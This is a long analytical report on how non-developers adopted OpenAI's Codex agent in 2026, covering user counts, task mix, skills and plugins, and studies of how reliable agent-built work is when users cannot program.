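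Writing a program also avoids a problem that language models have with long lists. A model that retypes 5,000 customer records to tidy them may skip a row or change a digit. If it writes a ten-line program instead, the computer applies the same rule to every row, and the user can run the program again next month. (If the rule is wrong, it will be wrong for every row.)

Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* (2026) gives examples of Codex use from OpenAI's June report. Executives build internal tools that reconcile files and produce weekly reports. The company GroundVue uses Codex to turn video and web pages about the public meetings of roughly 90,000 government bodies into structured records that people can search and compare.

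An invented example shows the steps. The office manager of three dental clinics has a spreadsheet of supply orders from each clinic, and wants to know how much they spend with each supplier per month. With Codex, the job might go like this:

1. Request: she puts the three files in a folder, gives Codex access to it and describes the table she wants.
2. Inspection: Codex reads the column names and some of the rows. It finds that one clinic writes dates with the day first, and that one supplier appears under two spellings.
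3. Programming: it writes a short program that puts all dates in one format, merges the two spellings, drops orders that someone entered twice and adds up the spending.
4. Running: the program stops with an error because a price column contains "n/a". Codex reads the error message, changes the program to set such rows aside and runs it again.
5. Checking: the three files contain 1,075 orders. The program dropped 15 duplicates and set aside two orders without a price, so the new table should cover 1,058. Codex confirms that it does.
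6. Delivery: it saves a new spreadsheet, leaves the originals alone and tells her about the merged supplier and the missing prices.
7. Revision: she asks for a chart, and Codex adds it.

A chatbot that can't run code could help with step 3, but the manager would have to run the program herself and paste any error message back into the chat. With an agent, she never needs to see the program. But Codex may not always do the check in step 5 unless she asks, and she may not know to ask.

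OpenAI's classifier should label this request as knowledge work, even though Codex wrote code to answer it.

### The command line, the price and the screen

In April 2025 the office manager would have had to install Codex and start it by typing commands. Even programmers were slow to take it up. Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026), a Chinese account of the product's first year, reports that OpenAI treated Codex as something of a research project, that it ran poorly on Windows, and that Anthropic's Claude Code already set the standard. Huxiu puts Codex's weekly users at about 600,000 in early 2026.

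On 2 February 2026 OpenAI released a Codex desktop app for Macs, which replaced typed commands with an ordinary window. Users could run several agents in it and manage each separately. People downloaded the app more than a million times in its first week, according to LatestLY (2026).

OpenAI also opened Codex to people on its free plan that month. The price had probably been a bigger barrier outside software, because an office worker who doubts that a coding agent would be useful is less likely to pay to try one than a programmer who knows what it is for. The software company Panto lists Codex at $0 on the Free plan, $8 a month on Go, $20 on Plus and from $100 on Pro.

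Offices that run on Windows could not use the Mac app. OpenAI later released a Windows version, and its current desktop app runs on both systems.

The next barrier was software that other programs can't easily reach, such as an old booking system with no way to export its data. On 16 April OpenAI released an update, which it called "Codex for (almost) Everything", that let Codex operate a computer through its screen by looking at what is displayed, clicking and typing. Ars Technica's *New Codex features include the ability to use your computer* (2026) reports that Codex could do this in the background and, according to OpenAI, without getting in the user's way. Ars Technica also described the update as an expansion into knowledge work by non-developers.

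A week later the company launched Codex Labs, which sends OpenAI staff into businesses to run workshops. Neowin presented Labs as a way to get teams outside engineering to use Codex. But the first item on OpenAI's list of what Labs provides is demonstrations of how teams "build, review, debug, document, and ship software", so engineers were clearly a large part of the intended audience. OpenAI also recruited consulting and technology firms, including Accenture and PwC, to help large companies adopt Codex.

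### How skills and plugins work

By then an office worker could open Codex, try it for free and let it use most of the software on a computer. But they had to explain their work to it each time and find the data it needed. Skills and plugins address both problems.

A skill is a folder containing a text file of instructions and sometimes templates or small programs. The file begins with a name and a short description. Codex loads only the name and description at first, then loads the full instructions when a request matches the description. A user can therefore install dozens of skills without filling the limited amount of text a model can process at once.

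For example, a finance team could write a skill for its monthly report that specifies which accounts to leave out, how to round the figures and what goes on the cover page. A new colleague could then ask for the March report and get it in the team's format without knowing these rules. Johnston and colleagues report that about a quarter of Codex users use skills.

A plugin combines skills with connections to other software. A connection lets Codex fetch customer records from a program such as Salesforce and, if it has permission, write changes back, so a salesperson doesn't have to export the records and give Codex the file.

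The six plugins that OpenAI released on 2 June contained 110 skills and connections to 62 apps. The sales plugin connects to Salesforce, HubSpot and Slack, among others. Someone preparing for a customer meeting could ask for a briefing, and Codex would follow the relevant skill, collect the customer's history and recent messages, and write a summary. After the meeting, it could draft the follow-up and update the customer's record.

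OpenAI advertised the plugins as needing "no coding" and said they worked as soon as a user installed them. Teams could also change them or build their own. On business and enterprise plans, administrators control what Codex may do in the connected apps, so an employee may still have to wait for approval. Some connections are useful only to people who already pay for the data. For example, the plugin for stock-market investors uses information from Moody's, FactSet and S&P, which sell it by subscription.

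### Correcting the work and sharing it

OpenAI released two other features with the plugins. One of them, annotations, lets users point to what they want changed, which is less tedious than describing one label on one chart in a long slide deck. The user selects the chart and types "clearer label", and Codex changes only that part. An investor could also highlight a claim in a report and ask where it came from. Developers could already annotate code and web pages, and in June OpenAI extended the feature to documents, spreadsheets and slides.

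Before Sites, Codex could build a dashboard or a small web app, but the result usually stayed on the user's computer. Letting colleagues use it meant putting it on a server, which is a job for a developer. With Sites, OpenAI hosts the page and gives it a web address that anyone in the same company workspace can open.

The Next Web gave the example of a financial analyst who turns a spreadsheet into a scenario planner. Colleagues can change the assumptions on a web page and see the results without downloading the file. The analyst can also ask Codex to keep the page up to date.

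In June, Sites was available only as a preview for business and enterprise customers, and enterprise administrators had to switch it on. In July, OpenAI included a hosted sites service in a wider release, as 9to5Mac's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Work agent, GPT-5.6 models now available* reported.

### An agent without "code" in its name

On 9 July OpenAI put the same technology into ChatGPT, which office workers already knew. The result, ChatGPT Work, takes a goal, splits it into steps and produces spreadsheets, slides, documents or small web apps. Users don't have to open a coding tool.

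OpenAI merged the apps at the same time. According to its help page, *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*, the Codex app became the ChatGPT desktop app when users updated it. The new app has three parts, Chat, Work and Codex, and opens in Codex for people who already used Codex.

The launch also caused some confusion. On the web and on phones, ChatGPT Work ran on OpenAI's computers. Only the desktop version could use files and programs on the user's own machine, and at launch it didn't show conversations from the web. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's explanation and judged that it didn't clear up the confusion.

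Since then Codex has moved back towards programmers. In September OpenAI introduced Codex Cloud, which keeps coding tasks running on its servers while the user's computer sleeps (Shivam, 2026, *OpenAI DevDay 2026*). In November it told users that it would merge Work's abilities into ordinary chat and keep Codex separate, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT could soon do much more than answer questions*. If office workers use those abilities in chat instead of Codex, the share of non-developers among Codex users could fall even as more non-developers use the technology behind Codex.

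### How many people use it now?

At its developer conference on 29 September, OpenAI gave the latest count for Codex and ChatGPT Work combined as more than 35 million weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That is about 3% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. Arutz Sheva's *OpenAI משנה כיוון* (2026) attributes a similar user count to Reuters.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a later count, or any count for Codex alone since July. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) gives the main numbers from a 2 December press briefing, including 100 million paying ChatGPT users, but none for Codex.

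The counts for 2026 line up with the product changes like this:

| Date | Weekly users | Products counted | Recent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of January | About 0.5 to 0.6 million | Codex | |
| Start of February | At most about 0.8 million | Codex | Mac app |
| End of February | 1.6 million | Codex | Free access, new model |
| Mid-March | 2 million | Codex | |
| 8 April | 3 million | Codex | |
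| About 22 April | 4 million | Codex | Control of the screen |
| End of May | 5 million | Codex | |
| 12 July | 6 million | Codex, according to The Next Web | Plugins, annotations and Sites in June; ChatGPT Work and new model on 9 July |
| Mid-July | 7 million, then 8 million | Sources disagree | |
| 21 July | 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | |
| 29 September | More than 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | |

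There also seems to be no newer figure for the share of non-developers than the 20% from June.

Non-developers most likely make up well over 20% of the combined 35 million users, since OpenAI aimed ChatGPT Work at office workers. If their share were still 20%, there would be 28 million developers, about seven times as many as in early June. How many non-developers use Codex itself is unknown.

### Why the counts are hard to compare

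Codex grew so quickly that its growth "since February" depends heavily on when in February the count starts. OpenAI's figure of more than sixfold growth by June starts from the launch of the desktop app. Later in February, OpenAI put the number of weekly users at 1.6 million in its funding announcement, and the increase from then to 5 million was about threefold.

Before February, people generally had to pay OpenAI to use Codex. Later counts also include anyone on a free plan who tried it even once that week. The increase since January therefore combines growth in paying users with growth in casual ones, and OpenAI hasn't said how many of the 5 million were on free plans.

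Another complication is that OpenAI limits how much each person can use Codex in a given period. When Codex reached 3 million weekly users on 8 April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reset everyone's limits and promised to do so again at every further million up to 10 million. Business Today's *OpenAI Codex celebrates 3 million weekly users* explains that a reset restores a person's full allowance, however much they have already used.

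The Next Web described the resets as a nudge toward adoption, but they probably inflated the amount of use more than the number of users. A person who uses up a weekly allowance on Monday already counts as active that week, and resets don't make them count again. Resets could still raise the number of users by attracting attention or by keeping people who would have given up in frustration.

OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* page lists a promotion that doubled the normal usage allowance on the $100-a-month plan until 31 May. Codex passed 5 million weekly users as the offer was ending, but the offer probably added few of them, since people who pay $100 a month were likely using Codex every week anyway.

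Altman said on 14 July that use of the company's agents had grown 2.5-fold in a week, while the number of users had risen at most 1.6-fold, from between 5 and 6 million to about 8 million. The average user was therefore using the agents much more. OpenAI had just released a new model, GPT-5.6, and suspended its cap on use in any five-hour period. If Altman kept his promise about resets, users also had their allowances renewed several times within days. Android Authority's *Bad news* (2026) reports that the cap returned for Plus subscribers in late August.

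Sources also disagree about what the 8 million refers to. The Next Web treated it as a count of Codex users. 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* described it as the total for Codex and ChatGPT Work. If The Next Web is right, Codex grew by more than half in six weeks, and ChatGPT Work had added roughly 2 million people by 21 July. If the figure is the combined total, Codex may have grown much less.

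The 6 million count of 12 July came three days after ChatGPT Work launched, so it too may not cover Codex alone. The last total that certainly does is the 5 million from the end of May, which the 20% figure is based on.

Later totals may be even harder to interpret. Once OpenAI merges Work into ordinary chat, someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe and then for a spreadsheet will have used a chatbot and an agent in the same conversation. The number of "agent users" will then depend on which requests OpenAI counts as agent use, and it could rise by tens of millions without anyone changing what they do.

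### Did the product changes bring in non-developers?

The strongest evidence for a link between easier access and adoption comes from February, when weekly users roughly doubled after the Mac app and free access had removed the two most obvious barriers. The earlier estimates of non-developers' share also fit, since they suggest that it rose quickly only after February.

But OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in the same few days as the app, and its own accounts of the growth differ. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to the company, weekly users had more than tripled with the new model's release. In its funding announcement, OpenAI dated the same tripling from the start of the year. LatestLY linked it to the app. All three could have contributed, but the totals don't show how much each did. They also don't separate developers from everyone else, so February's new users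 may have been mostly programmers who preferred an app to the command line.

The timing of Codex's growth is weaker evidence for the April update's effect. Codex gained its fourth million users in the two weeks around the update, but the first of those weeks came before the release. Growth then slowed sharply in May. It slowed again after the June release, to about 3% a week, until the new model and ChatGPT Work arrived in July. Codex's growth was therefore slowing in the months when OpenAI was adding most of its features for office workers. The features may still have worked, because most users were developers and a slowdown among them could hide a rise among everyone else.

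The June plugins can't explain the June figures, because OpenAI released both on the same day and the non-developers it counted had started using Codex without the plugins. OpenAI may even have built plugins for analysts and marketers because it saw that they were already using Codex.

OpenAI's own staff are a similar case. According to the company's companion post to the research paper, its average engineer began using Codex more than ChatGPT in December 2025. Its legal, finance and recruiting teams followed around April 2026. The lawyers made this change about two months before the first role plugins came out, and the legal plugin was still listed as "coming soon" in June, so they evidently didn't need a plugin for their profession. However, OpenAI's lawyers work alongside the people who build Codex and may have had early access to its features, so lawyers elsewhere might need more help.

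OpenAI could test some of this with data it already has. The desktop app reached Macs before Windows, and ChatGPT Work reached Pro, Enterprise and Edu a few days before Plus and Business subscribers. If the number of non-developers rose first among the people who got each product first, that would be much better evidence than a national or worldwide total. OpenAI has published no such comparison.

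## What do non-developers use Codex for, and how heavily?

People OpenAI classes as knowledge workers mostly use Codex to produce documents and other files, but nearly half of them also have it write code in a given week. It is harder to tell how heavily they use it, because most of OpenAI's measures of heavy use cover all Codex users, including developers. Lawyers are one of the few non-technical groups with separate figures. By June 2026, most lawyers at outside firms had barely used Codex, while a few used it a great deal.

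### What knowledge workers ask for

In its 2 June report, OpenAI gave the share of knowledge workers who used Codex for four kinds of task each week. Help Net Security adds a fifth, application management. The names match categories in the task list that Johnston and colleagues published three weeks later, so that list probably shows what each one covers:

| Kind of task | Knowledge workers doing it each week | What the task list includes |
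|---|---|---|
| Knowledge artifacts | 72% | Documents, slides, spreadsheets, PDFs, images, audio and video |
| Engineering operations | 47% | Setting up what a program needs to run, scheduling jobs, managing versions of code, releasing software, investigating faults in live systems |
| Code implementation | 46% | New apps, dashboards and internal tools, changes to existing software, games, bug fixes |
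| Application management | 42% | Configuring Codex itself, entering data into forms and records, acting on websites |
| Research | 41% | Searching the web or company documents, studying competitors, following financial markets |

The percentages add up to 248% because each person counted once under every kind of task they requested that week. The average knowledge worker used Codex for about two and a half of these five kinds in a week. Data analysis, which OpenAI named the fastest-growing kind, is not among the five.

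These figures measure how many people use Codex for each kind of task, not how much they use it for each. Suppose a marketer makes 20 requests in a week: 14 for slides and advertising copy, four for research on competitors, and two to fix a broken form on a web page. She counts once each under artifacts, research and code implementation, although only a tenth of her requests were about code.

Johnston and colleagues used a language model to give each request one of about 40 labels, grouped into ten broad categories. The label depends on the outcome the user wants, regardless of the steps Codex takes to get there. So the office manager's table of dental supplies would count under data analysis or knowledge artifacts. People count under code implementation only if they asked for software or a change to it. The 46% therefore excludes everyone for whom Codex wrote code only as a step toward some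 other result.

"Engineering operations" includes professional work, such as investigating an outage in a live system, but also tasks that come up for anyone who has a program, however small. If a new dashboard won't start because a password is missing, fixing it counts as environment configuration. Having Codex run a report every Monday counts as job management. The published figures barely support even a guess, but tasks like these seem likelier than outages to make up most of the 47%.

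The 47% and the 46% may be largely the same people, since someone who has Codex build a tool usually needs help running it too. The share of knowledge workers who do at least one of the two each week is therefore somewhere between 47%, if the groups overlap completely, and 93%, if they don't overlap at all. Application management is also a mixed category, because it includes time people spend setting up Codex before it does any work for them.

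### Non-developers who have Codex write code

Nearly half of the people labeled "non-developers" ask for software. The label only means that they make another kind of request more often. OpenAI also uses separate classifiers for people and tasks, so a product manager's request for a dashboard could count as product management when OpenAI labels the person and as code implementation when it labels the task.

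Some of the 46% may also be mislabelled engineers. In the earlier invented example, where a tenth of engineers were mislabelled, eight of the 26 "knowledge workers" were engineers. If 46% of the 26 had Codex write code, that would be about 12 people. Those 12 could include all eight engineers, in which case only four of the other 18, or 22%, had Codex write code.

Data sorted by job avoids this problem and also shows a lot of technical work. In its August bulletin on business customers, OpenAI reported on a sample of more than 10 million messages to its products. Coding and "system or agent operations" together made up nearly 75% of the messages to agents. System or agent operations alone made up 32% of agent messages in recruiting, 26% in sales, 25% in policy and 24% in communications. OpenAI didn't define the term, so some of these messages may only concern the agent's own settings.

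Johnston and colleagues found a similar pattern when they grouped outside users by job title. Engineering operations was the most prominent use overall, but sales, marketing and recruiting staff also used Codex heavily for documents and other artifacts. Executives and managers devoted a larger share of their use to artifacts than other staff. Code implementation was especially common among early-career workers and contractors. These are shares of output tokens, so a few recruiters with big technical projects could outweigh many who only wanted job adverts.

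### The cases OpenAI chose

OpenAI's June report profiles four users or companies. One of them, GroundVue, makes records of public meetings searchable. It has Codex find obscure sources and build systems that keep collecting from them. According to OpenAI, tasks that once took days or weeks now take minutes.

Proaction is a five-person company that helps businesses manage vehicle fleets. Its co-founder, Colin Knudsen, uses Codex in sales. After talking to a potential customer, he has Codex turn the conversation into a proposal and a working demonstration that fits the customer's operations.

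Taiyo Inoue, the mathematics professor whose scripts update his course pages in Canvas, has used the hours he saves to redesign his classes around solving problems together. The fourth user, Luke Xing, has hearing loss in one ear. He described the problem to Codex in plain language and got a desktop app that tests his hearing and adjusts the sound on different devices.

OpenAI picked these cases to promote Codex, and its only evidence for the time saved is what users or the company say. The cases also poorly represent the task mix, since all four involve building software, while knowledge workers most commonly use Codex to produce artifacts. OpenAI's classifier might even count these users as developers, depending on what else they ask for.

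Axios supplies an example that OpenAI didn't choose. One of its reporters, who knew no code beyond early-2000s HTML, spent a month using Codex and Claude Code for work and errands. The agents filled out expense reports, sorted email, booked hair appointments and reported packages stolen from the reporter's building, none of which required new software.

Developers use Codex for office work too. At an event that OpenAI (2026) recorded in July, Drew Johnston, the paper's lead author, said he uses Codex to prepare for a weekly meeting with the company's chief economist. It goes through his calendar, messages and task list and writes a one-page summary of his week. Johnston had tried doing this by hand a few times and found it "super painful".

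### Trying Codex and relying on it

The adoption rates given earlier (under 1% of active users on personal plans, 17.3% on business and enterprise plans and nearly 98% of OpenAI's staff) include anyone who made at least one Codex request in 28 days.

Such a count is a poor guide to heavy use, as the figures for legal staff at outside firms show. Codex produced 1.9% of the average legal user's output tokens, but 17.6% of the output tokens for all legal users combined. The lower figure is the average of each person's share, so everyone counts equally. The higher one pools everyone's tokens, which gives more weight to people who generate more.

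An invented firm with 100 lawyers comes close to both figures:

| Lawyers | ChatGPT tokens each | Codex tokens each | Codex share for each lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 10,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 5,000 | 105,000 | 95% |

The 100 individual shares average 1.9%, but the two Codex users generate 17.5% of the firm's tokens with Codex (210,000 of 1.2 million).

Real firms are more complicated, but the 1.9% average limits how many legal users could have relied heavily on Codex. At most 3.8% of them could have generated half or more of their tokens with it, because any larger share would have pushed the average above 1.9%.

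Engineers show a similar gap, with 26.8% for the average user and 88.3% for the group. If we assume for simplicity that everyone who uses Codex has given up ChatGPT, an engineer on Codex would generate about 21 times as many tokens as an engineer on ChatGPT, and a lawyer on Codex about 11 times as many as a lawyer on ChatGPT. So even the lawyers who adopted Codex seem to have increased their output less than engineers did.

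Tokens don't measure economic value, as Virtualization Review's *Codex Study Points to Work's Agentic AI Future* also noted, so using fewer of them doesn't mean getting less out of Codex. A new app takes far more text than a warning about one clause in a contract, but the warning may be worth more.

OpenAI's own lawyers use Codex much more heavily than lawyers elsewhere. According to OpenAI, its average lawyer generates more than 85% of their output tokens with Codex. The company's legal and recruiting staff hardly used it in January, but their share reached about 20% by early April and about 75% within another month.

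The paper briefly addresses whether OpenAI encourages its staff to use Codex, although The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots* objected that it doesn't. Johnston and colleagues report that the April rise coincided with a company-wide effort that included training sessions, and that staff face no limits on how much they use AI. At the July event, Johnston said that Codex had long been able to do much of this work, and that teams mainly needed an enthusiastic colleague and a willingness to rethink their routines. If he is right, lawyers elsewhere could adopt Codex quickly too, but most firms have less reason to push them than OpenAI, which sells the product.

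The New Indian Express reported that weekly Codex users in India had grown 27-fold since the start of 2026, while daily interactions had grown more than 20-fold by late April. The two figures may cover slightly different periods, but they suggest that usage grew mainly because more people were using Codex, not because the average user was making many more requests.

### Skills and day-long tasks

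OpenAI's headline figures for more advanced use don't separate non-developers from developers. Among everyone who used Codex in a given week, the share who used at least one skill (a set of reusable instructions) rose from 5.4% on 1 March to 26.6% on 11 June. By then, it was 25.7% on personal plans, 30.4% on business and enterprise plans, and 96.2% among OpenAI's staff.

At OpenAI's July event, a data scientist showed how her team uses a skill for its weekly report on the company's main measures, which can take a day or two to prepare. Codex drafts the report every Thursday morning, and she checks the data and explanations before sharing it.

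Much skill use is simple. Image generation is a preinstalled skill in Codex, so someone who asks for one picture in a week counts as a skill user. Johnston and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to plugins and to skills that users or their organizations wrote, which suggests that people were doing more than making pictures. But outside OpenAI, skills were most common in technical work, so developers may account for much of the increase.

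The August bulletin reports lower weekly skill use, at 3% in typical firms and 19% in the firms that use AI most, probably because it counts everyone at a firm who uses OpenAI's products, including people who only use ChatGPT. If 17.3% of business users are on Codex and 30.4% of those use skills, then about 5% of all business users use skills, which falls between the bulletin's two figures.

Johnston and colleagues based their figures for long tasks on a narrower group, a 0.1% random sample of people on personal plans who had agreed to let OpenAI train its models on their data. In December 2025, 2.1% of the Codex users in this sample made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. By May 2026, 25.6% did. The share who made a request that would take such a person at least one hour rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

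The task lengths are estimates, not measured times. The team had gpt-5-mini read each conversation and estimate how many minutes of hands-on work an experienced person would need without AI. They told it to ignore waiting time, approvals and the time Codex itself took.

To test the model's time estimates, the team collected them for 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and compared them with the average time of the five fastest human solvers. The correlation was 0.65 with those times and 0.69 with the site's difficulty scores, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The model is therefore reasonably good at telling hard programming puzzles from easy ones, although its estimates were generally longer than the fastest solvers' times.

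The test doesn't show that a task the model estimates at eight hours would take that long. It also doesn't cover memos, market research or any of the other office work that knowledge workers mostly ask for. OpenAI describes the time thresholds as "directional rather than exact".

The December figure may also be based on very few people. Codex had about 500,000 to 600,000 weekly users at the start of January, so a 0.1% sample would have included several hundred. About ten people would make up 2.1% of that group.

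Making more requests also raises a user's chance of being counted, because one long request in a month is enough. Suppose one request in 100 is an eight-hour task. Someone who makes two requests a month has about a 2% chance of making a long one, and someone who makes 30 has a 26% chance. An increase like that could produce the whole rise in the eight-hour share even if people asked for the same things, but it would also have pushed the one-hour share from 35.4% to nearly 100%, and that share only reached 70.2%. People probably did start asking for bigger things, unless a minority of users made most of the extra requests.

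A person who can't program can pass the eight-hour mark with a one-sentence request for a complete app. The model estimates the size of the request whether or not Codex completes it, so Axios went further than the data when it described the one-hour requests as "estimated to save more than an hour of human work".

### How many people run several tasks at once?

The three conflicting figures mentioned earlier compare like this:

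| Source | Share running tasks in parallel | Period | Share in mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's report, 2 June | About 50% | At some point in a day | Under a third |
| Axios, from an early look at the report | More than 60% | At some point in a day | Under half |
| Johnston and colleagues, 25 June | 33% on business and enterprise plans, 36% on personal plans | At some point in a week | Not given |

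Axios's June and April figures are both higher than those in the published report, so a single typo probably doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI may have changed its definition or corrected its calculation after sharing the draft. Axios later corrected other details in the article but left the 60% figure unchanged.

The paper's figures are harder to reconcile with the report's. For the same group, the share of people who run two tasks at once should be higher over a week than over a day, because they have more chances to do it, but the weekly share is lower.

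The two figures may differ because they count different users. Suppose 100 people use Codex in a week. Of these, 34 use it every day and always run tasks in parallel, while the other 66 use it every second day and never run tasks in parallel. The weekly share is 34%. But on an average day only 67 people are active, the 34 heavy users and 33 of the others, so the daily share is 51%. If OpenAI's report counted only people active on a given day, its figure could be 50% even if users behaved much as the paper describes.

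The paper's requirement that tasks overlap for at least 30 seconds would also lower its figure. A looser definition could include someone who starts a second task just as the first is finishing. Leaving out OpenAI's staff makes little difference, even though 89% of them ran tasks in parallel, because they are a tiny fraction of the 5 million users.

In its report, OpenAI wrote that parallel use lets "a single knowledge worker operate at the scale of a small team". But the 50% figure for parallel use covers all Codex users, about three-quarters of whom were developers. It could be correct even if no knowledge workers ran tasks in parallel, as long as two-thirds of developers did.

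## How good is the work when the user is not a programmer?

People who know their subject but can't program seem to finish tasks with a coding agent almost as often as programmers do. They are less able to notice when the work is wrong. Most of the AI-built web apps in one large audit had security flaws.

OpenAI's data on Codex don't show how good the work is. Johnston and colleagues measured users, output tokens, skills, running time and the estimated length of the tasks people requested. None of these figures falls if a user throws the result away or makes a bad decision based on it. The team describes software as a field where AI output is comparatively easy to check, which is less true of the market research and reports that knowledge workers often ask for.

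### A sales table with orders missing

Suppose a sales manager gives Codex an export of 1,200 orders and asks for total sales by region. The export writes small amounts plainly, as in "400.00", but puts a comma in amounts of a thousand or more, as in "2,500.00". Codex's program can't read a number with a comma in it, so it treats those amounts as blank and drops the rows:

| | Orders | Total sales |
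|---|---|---|
| In the export | 1,200 | $690,000 |
| In the finished table | 1,100 | $440,000 |

Only 8% of the orders are missing, but they are the largest ones and make up 36% of sales. The program runs without an error message and the table looks tidy. If one region has most of the big customers, it could fall from first place to last, and the manager might cut its budget.

A programmer who read the code might spot the line that turns unreadable amounts into blanks. If the manager thought to check, he could catch the mistake without reading any code, by comparing the total with the company's accounts or by recognizing that the region never sells so little. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for auditing AI-generated code, describes such quiet failures as a consistent tendency. The program keeps running after an error, whereas a crash would have alerted the user.

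The manager might have made the same mistake without AI. If the export stores the large amounts as text, Excel's SUM function also skips them without an error message. Offices have long relied on spreadsheets that nobody checked, so it is often fairer to compare his Codex table with his own spreadsheet than with a professional's program. None of the studies below makes that comparison. In a spreadsheet, though, the skipped amounts are at least visible above the total, whereas someone who receives only a finished table has nothing to compare it with.

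Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested how well business staff catch mistakes in AI-generated data analyses. They recruited ten people in marketing, sales or business development who had no professional experience in programming or data science. Each person reviewed eight AI analyses of a fictional television company's sales, each with at least one flaw. The researchers warned participants on every task that the AI often made mistakes and offered a bonus to the three best reviewers.

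All ten reviewers missed some serious flaws, and no flaw was obvious to all of them. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000, which half the reviewers noticed. Most missed that an analysis of sales peaks had ignored holidays, although noticing this takes knowledge of marketing, not statistics.

In a second survey, Virk and Liu showed 18 people the AI's method in clear steps. Eight of the nine who saw only the steps caught the pricing flaw, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives to each step. The samples are tiny, but extra explanation apparently doesn't always help.

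The AI was Llama 3.1, a model far weaker than today's, and the reviewers saw only a description of each analysis. But the test was easier than real work in one respect, because the researchers had made sure each description matched the code. In real work, the sales manager's agent might report only that it had added up sales by region. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be just as hard to spot, and users who rarely find a mistake have less reason to look for one.

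### Does it help more to know the subject or to know programming?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), by Zoe Hitzig and four colleagues, is the best evidence that subject knowledge can make up for a lack of programming experience. The team analysed about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 users of Anthropic's Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026.

A language model read each session and rated the user's expertise at that task. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they state exactly which rules a script must enforce and catch a case it gets wrong. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. The model also inferred each user's occupation from clues such as file names and vocabulary, which worked for about 70% of sessions.

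Finally, it judged whether the person had achieved what they set out to do. To count as a "verified" success, a session also needed firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved changes to a project's code or the user's explicit confirmation. The results look like this:

| Sessions | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Novices at the task | 15% | 77% |
| Intermediate users to experts | 28% to 33% | 91% to 92% |
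| Software occupations, sessions that produced code | 34% | 89% |
| Other occupations, sessions that produced code | 29% | 88% |

Novices reached verified success about half as often as everyone else, even among sessions with similar tasks, dates and types of user. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for the rest. The differences between occupations were much smaller, and managers did slightly better than software engineers.

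These figures can count a wrong result as a verified success if the user approves it, which matters for non-programmers. If the sales manager had told the agent that the table was just what he needed, his session could have counted as a verified success with 36% of the sales missing. The measure might also undercount non-programmers' successes, since they are less likely to run tests or save their work the way programmers do.

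The link between expertise and success may also be partly circular. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look like a novice. People outside software who choose a coding agent are probably more confident with computers than their colleagues. Anthropic sells the product and acknowledges that it can't see whether anyone used the results.

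A smaller but more controlled study found that programming knowledge helps even when users don't see the code. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) asked 100 university students to create small web apps by describing them to an AI agent. ("Vibe coding" means leaving the code to an AI and judging the software by how it behaves.) The students could test and refine their apps but never saw the code, and a person graded the results.

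Students who scored higher on a computer science test tended to build better apps (a correlation of 0.39), as did stronger writers (0.29). Computer science scores accounted for about 15% of the variation in app quality, and writing skill for about 8%. Computer science scores still predicted success after adjusting for general reasoning ability.

The two findings are compatible. The students worked from sample apps the researchers had given them, so they couldn't draw on years of job experience, as an accountant automating the monthly accounts can. Anthropic's measure of expertise also includes programming knowledge when the task is about programming, so it doesn't fully separate that knowledge from expertise in the user's own field.

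Subject experts also improve on what agents do alone. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) tested office tasks that depend on many related files. At every level of difficulty, 20 experts who could use agents as assistants scored well above agents working by themselves. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with people on 16 tasks in fields such as data analysis, writing and design. The agents worked more efficiently but produced worse results and sometimes made things up. Agents have improved since, so the gaps may now be smaller.

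### Developers correct their agents all the time

People who can program often challenge what an agent gives them. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to log their work with Codex, Claude Code and other agents. In the Claude Code sessions, about 69% of the total, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on half of all turns, while the agent stopped to ask them a question on only about 3%.

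The developers kept 59% of the code that agents wrote. Baumann and colleagues defined vibe-coding sessions as those where the agent wrote at least 99% of the final code, and in these sessions the developers kept 65%. They point out that the share could be higher because the code was better or because the users were less careful.

Users can object on half of all turns without half the work being wrong, since the most common type of user, the "expert nitpicker", has a clear goal and keeps adjusting the details. An AI rater scored 87.5% of sessions at 50 or more out of 100. Users also kept a larger share of the code than the 44% in the April 2026 version of the data, although the newer version covers many more projects and a different mix of agents. But the dataset misses some sessions in which the user abandoned everything the agent wrote, so these results are probably too favorable.

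Non-programmers can make many of the same corrections as programmers. A designer can see that a button is in the wrong place and ask the agent to move it. But few people will notice that a security check is missing if they don't know such checks exist.

### How much time is left after checking?

Checking an agent's work takes time, which reduces the time the agent saves. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares two products from the AI company Perplexity: Search, which answers questions, and Computer, an agent that carries out tasks. It uses 10,000 pairs of sessions in which the same person gave both products almost the same opening request.

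Computer worked by itself for an average of 26 minutes per session, and Search for 33 seconds. The team estimated that a person would need 269 minutes to finish the task with Search and 36 minutes with Computer, or 87% less time.

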